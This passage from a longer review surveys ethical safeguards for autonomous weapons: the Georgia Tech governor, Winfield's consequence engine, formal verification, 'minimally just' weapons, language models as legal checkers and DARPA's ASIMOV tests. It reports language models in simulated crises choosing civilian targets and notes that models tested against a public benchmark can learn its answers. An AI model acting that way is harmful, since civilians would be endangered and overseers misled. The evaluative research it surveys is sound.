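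Winfield and colleagues note that their rule resembles Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, "through inaction", allow one to come to harm. The part about inaction makes the robot go to the rescue. It would be dangerous in a weapon, because if the engine predicted that a man was about to kill someone, shooting him could be the action with the lowest total harm. A designer who used a consequence engine to limit a weapon should let it veto shots but never propose them.

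Winfield has since become more doubtful about ethical robots. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes an experiment by Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst in which one humanoid robot helped another, which stood in for a person, to choose correctly in a game. The helper predicted the other robot's next choice and waved its arms if that choice was wrong. One very simple change to the helper's logic made it competitive and another made it aggressive, because a robot that can predict what would help a person can also predict what would hurt them.

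This is a real concern for weapons. The Georgia Tech governor searches for the release point that harms the fewest civilians, and reversing one comparison in the code would make it search for the point that harms the most. An army that wants to kill civilians has little need for such software, so the greater risk is probably that an intruder or a careless update reverses the comparison. Winfield wrote in 2025 that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and that there probably would not be for some years.

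### What a formal proof covers

Model checking tests software by using one program to explore every state that another can reach and check whether any of them breaks a stated rule. The checker reports the sequence of events that led to any violation it finds. If it finds none, the rule holds for every sequence the model includes.

For example, an engineer who checked the rule "if the operator has pressed stop, the robot does not fire" would quickly find the flaw in the Georgia Tech override, which a team that tested only a few typical missions might never find.

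Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied model checking to ethical choices in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Their examples include unmanned civil aircraft in emergencies where every option breaks some rule. The aircraft's decisions come from an agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Designers rank the ethical rules by seriousness, and the agent chooses the plan that does least wrong by that ranking. In simplified form, the property to prove is:

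chosen(a) → rank(a) ≤ rank(b), for every available option b

Each option is ranked by the most serious rule that the agent believes the option would break. Suppose an aircraft with little fuel can land on an empty road, which would damage property, or in a field where people are picnicking. If the designers ranked harm to people as worse than damage to property, the proof guarantees that the aircraft will choose the road.

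The proof shows only that the agent makes the right choice given its beliefs. If the camera has missed a cyclist, the agent believes the road is empty and lands there, and the proof still holds. The proof also assumes that the designers ranked the rules sensibly and listed every rule that each plan would break. For a weapon, this kind of proof could show that the governor never approves a shot at anything labelled "hospital", but not that the label is right or that the rule matches the treaty.

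In 2015, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to a consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They and Paul Bremner then demonstrated a robot with a formally verified ethical reasoner in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). In *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2021), Rafael Cardoso, Angelo Ferrando, Dennis and Fisher built governors out of agents, some of which gather evidence about a proposed action while another decides whether to allow it.

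The dithering robot shows that engineers need to choose carefully which property to prove. Whenever two people are in equal danger, going towards either one satisfies the rule that the robot must choose the least dangerous action. A proof about single decisions could therefore hold in all 33 runs, including the 14 in which the robot saved nobody. The engineers would need a rule about the whole sequence of decisions, such as "once the robot starts to help someone, it continues until that person is safe or beyond help". Model checkers can test rules of this kind, but only if someone thinks to specify them.

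### A short list of things not to attack

The Australian researchers Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz proposed a much less ambitious machine in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons: The Moral Imperative for Minimally-Just Autonomy* (2018). Their "minimally just" weapon would only recognise things that are clearly protected, such as a red cross, a protected site or a person who is surrendering, and refuse to attack them. This check would be built into the weapon, so it could work after launch, when the operator may no longer be able to see the target or contact the weapon. People would still choose the targets, whereas a "maximally just" weapon would make every legal judgement itself, as Arkin hoped a robot eventually could.

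The proposal avoids the hardest legal judgements, because the weapon does not decide whether someone is a combatant or whether civilian harm is excessive. If its recognition software misses a red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. Even imperfect software could therefore save lives, whereas a weapon that chooses its own targets needs to be right nearly every time.

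As a hypothetical example of the trade-off, suppose that one missile in 1,000 would otherwise hit a protected target, and that the software recognises 80% of protected targets and wrongly refuses 1% of lawful ones. Out of 1,000 missiles, it would prevent 0.8 unlawful strikes on average and abandon about 10 lawful ones, a loss most armies could accept.

The benefit shrinks if operators become careless because they trust the software. With these numbers, the software lets through one protected target in five, so the operators' error rate would have to rise fivefold to cancel the benefit. This seems unlikely but possible, given how strongly automation bias can affect people.

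In October 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the crew had misidentified the building and that it had no internationally recognised symbol readily visible at night. Software that looked only for red crosses would probably have allowed the attack. But the charity had given the military the hospital's coordinates, so software with an up-to-date list of protected places could have blocked it. Such a list might save more lives than software that looks for symbols, and it is much easier to build.

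One objection is that enemies will misuse the symbols, for example by painting red crosses on tanks to protect them from missiles. Defenders of the idea can answer that the law already forbids this, and that using the emblem to kill by treachery is a war crime. A commander who has good evidence of misuse can also switch off the check or send a different weapon, so the misuse would delay an attack but not prevent it.

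The answer is reasonable, but it ignores how commanders would respond to misuse. False crosses are easy to paint, and some armed groups do not fear prosecution. After a few weeks of false crosses, commanders would routinely switch the check off, and real ambulances would lose its protection. Symbols are most useful when the weapon can confirm them from another source, such as the list of protected places or a radio beacon with a digital signature that only a trusted body can issue. Surrender is harder to confirm, because a surrendering soldier is unlikely to have a beacon.

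Galliott and Scholz argue for the idea in their paper but do not report a test of a weapon. The Australian company Athena AI has since developed software that uses the same kind of recognition to advise military operators where protected people and places are. To justify the proposal fully, someone would have to publish how often such software recognises real and false symbols through dust, at night and at missile speed.

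### Language models as legal checkers

A language model could be used to assess whether a proposed attack is lawful, given the rules of engagement and a description of the scene. An early experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School project was not encouraging. In December 2020 a programmer connected the project's pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used the language model GPT-3. The responses were "occasionally outlandish", according to the project's page.

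Models have improved a lot since then. In *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), John Mavi and colleagues gave eight leading models requests that openly violated the law of war. Most of the models refused, and a standard safety instruction made many of them explain their refusals better. Requests in technical language or for computer code exposed more weaknesses. This matters for weapons because a targeting system would describe an attack in technical language and never label it unlawful.

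*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, as military planners in 90 simulated crises. It argues that the debate about autonomous weapons risks overlooking language models, which armed forces are already exploring as aids to decisions about force. All three models chose some civilian targets. Llama chose about 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini about 0.9. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on.

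The tested models are now several generations old, and newer ones might do much better. They also had to plan attacks, which is harder than a checker's job of judging one attack that somebody else has proposed. But the difference between Llama and Gemini matters whatever the generation, because if two models apply the same law so differently, an army that picks one for its price or speed is also picking a level of civilian harm, perhaps without realising it.

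A proper test of a legal checker would use pairs of nearly identical cases. In one pair, a soldier aims a rifle in the first case and, in the second, has dropped it and raised his hands, so the answer should change. In another pair, only the name of the country differs, so the answer should stay the same. The testers should report wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately. They should also use cases the developer has never seen, since a model can learn the answers to a public test.

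Even a model that passed would suit some positions better than others. It could take a minute to assess a strike planned for tomorrow, but not one by a missile 12 seconds from impact. Having one model check another also gives less protection than it seems to if both learned from similar text, because they may make the same mistake. A weapon's checker would also depend on the same sensors as the rest of the system, so if farmers were described to it as armed men, it could approve the attack even if it knew the law perfectly.

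### DARPA's attempt to measure ethics

These designs are hard to compare because each team chose its own test. DARPA's ASIMOV programme is trying to create a common test. According to DARPA (2024), the programme is developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or the algorithms that would control them.

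DARPA gave contracts to seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab, the research arm of RTX (formerly Raytheon) and the University of New South Wales. *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025) reports that Arizona State University is working with the Australian team. The contractors are building software that generates many versions of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty. A tester might start with a lone tank in a desert, then add a village, then a crowd, then a soldier who may be surrendering.

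In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the hoped-for scale to Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used measure of how mature a technology is. Having two measurements is an advantage because a score that ignored difficulty would reward developers for choosing easy tests. An error-free test in an empty desert, for example, proves very little about a weapon.

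The comparison with technology levels is also risky. Engineers can usually agree on whether a device has worked outside the laboratory, but experts on the law of war may disagree about whether an attack was proportionate. DARPA's definition of the values to be measured emphasises following the commander's intent. If a commander wants an unlawful attack, a weapon cannot follow both the intent and the law, so the two need separate scores. In a combined score, high marks for obedience could offset low marks for legality.

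DARPA also plans to make the tools public. This will let outsiders find faults in the tests, but also let developers train weapons to pass them. The best solution would be to publish the method and keep some scenarios secret, as examination boards do.

The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme in two phases, so it should finish around the end of 2026. Its published work so far includes the scoring scheme for weapons by Arkin, Wagner and their colleagues at Lockheed Martin, which gives no evidence that any weapon in service would score well.

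### The tests side by side

No published test combined an ethical check with a real weapon. The only tests on real hardware used small, unarmed laboratory robots.

| Design | Where the check sits | What it examines | Test and result | Real hardware? | Weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech governor | Between controller and weapon | One proposed shot | Staged drone missions; it blocked and approved shots as designed | No | Simulated |
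| Naval Postgraduate School mission orders | In the orders, before and during each task | Whether a task would break a constraint | Testers and simulators ran example missions; the logic mostly worked as designed | Only in earlier sea trials without ethical constraints | Simulated |
| Winfield's consequence engine | Beside the robot's controller | Predicted results of about 30 actions | Saved one person in every run; with two in danger, saved nobody in 14 of 33 runs | Yes, small wheeled robots | None |
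| Formally verified reasoners and governors | In the part that makes the decision | Every choice the agent could make from its beliefs | Proofs that the agent follows its ranking of rules | Yes, in one robot demonstration | None |
| Minimally just weapon | In the weapon, until impact | Protected symbols, places and people | The 2018 proposal reports no weapon test | No | None |
| Language models | In planning | A written request or scenario | Most models refused openly unlawful requests; all three simulated planners chose some civilian targets | No | Simulated |
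| ASIMOV | Before deployment | A weapon's performance in scenarios of rising difficulty | Scoring methods published; no known score for a weapon in service | No | Simulated |
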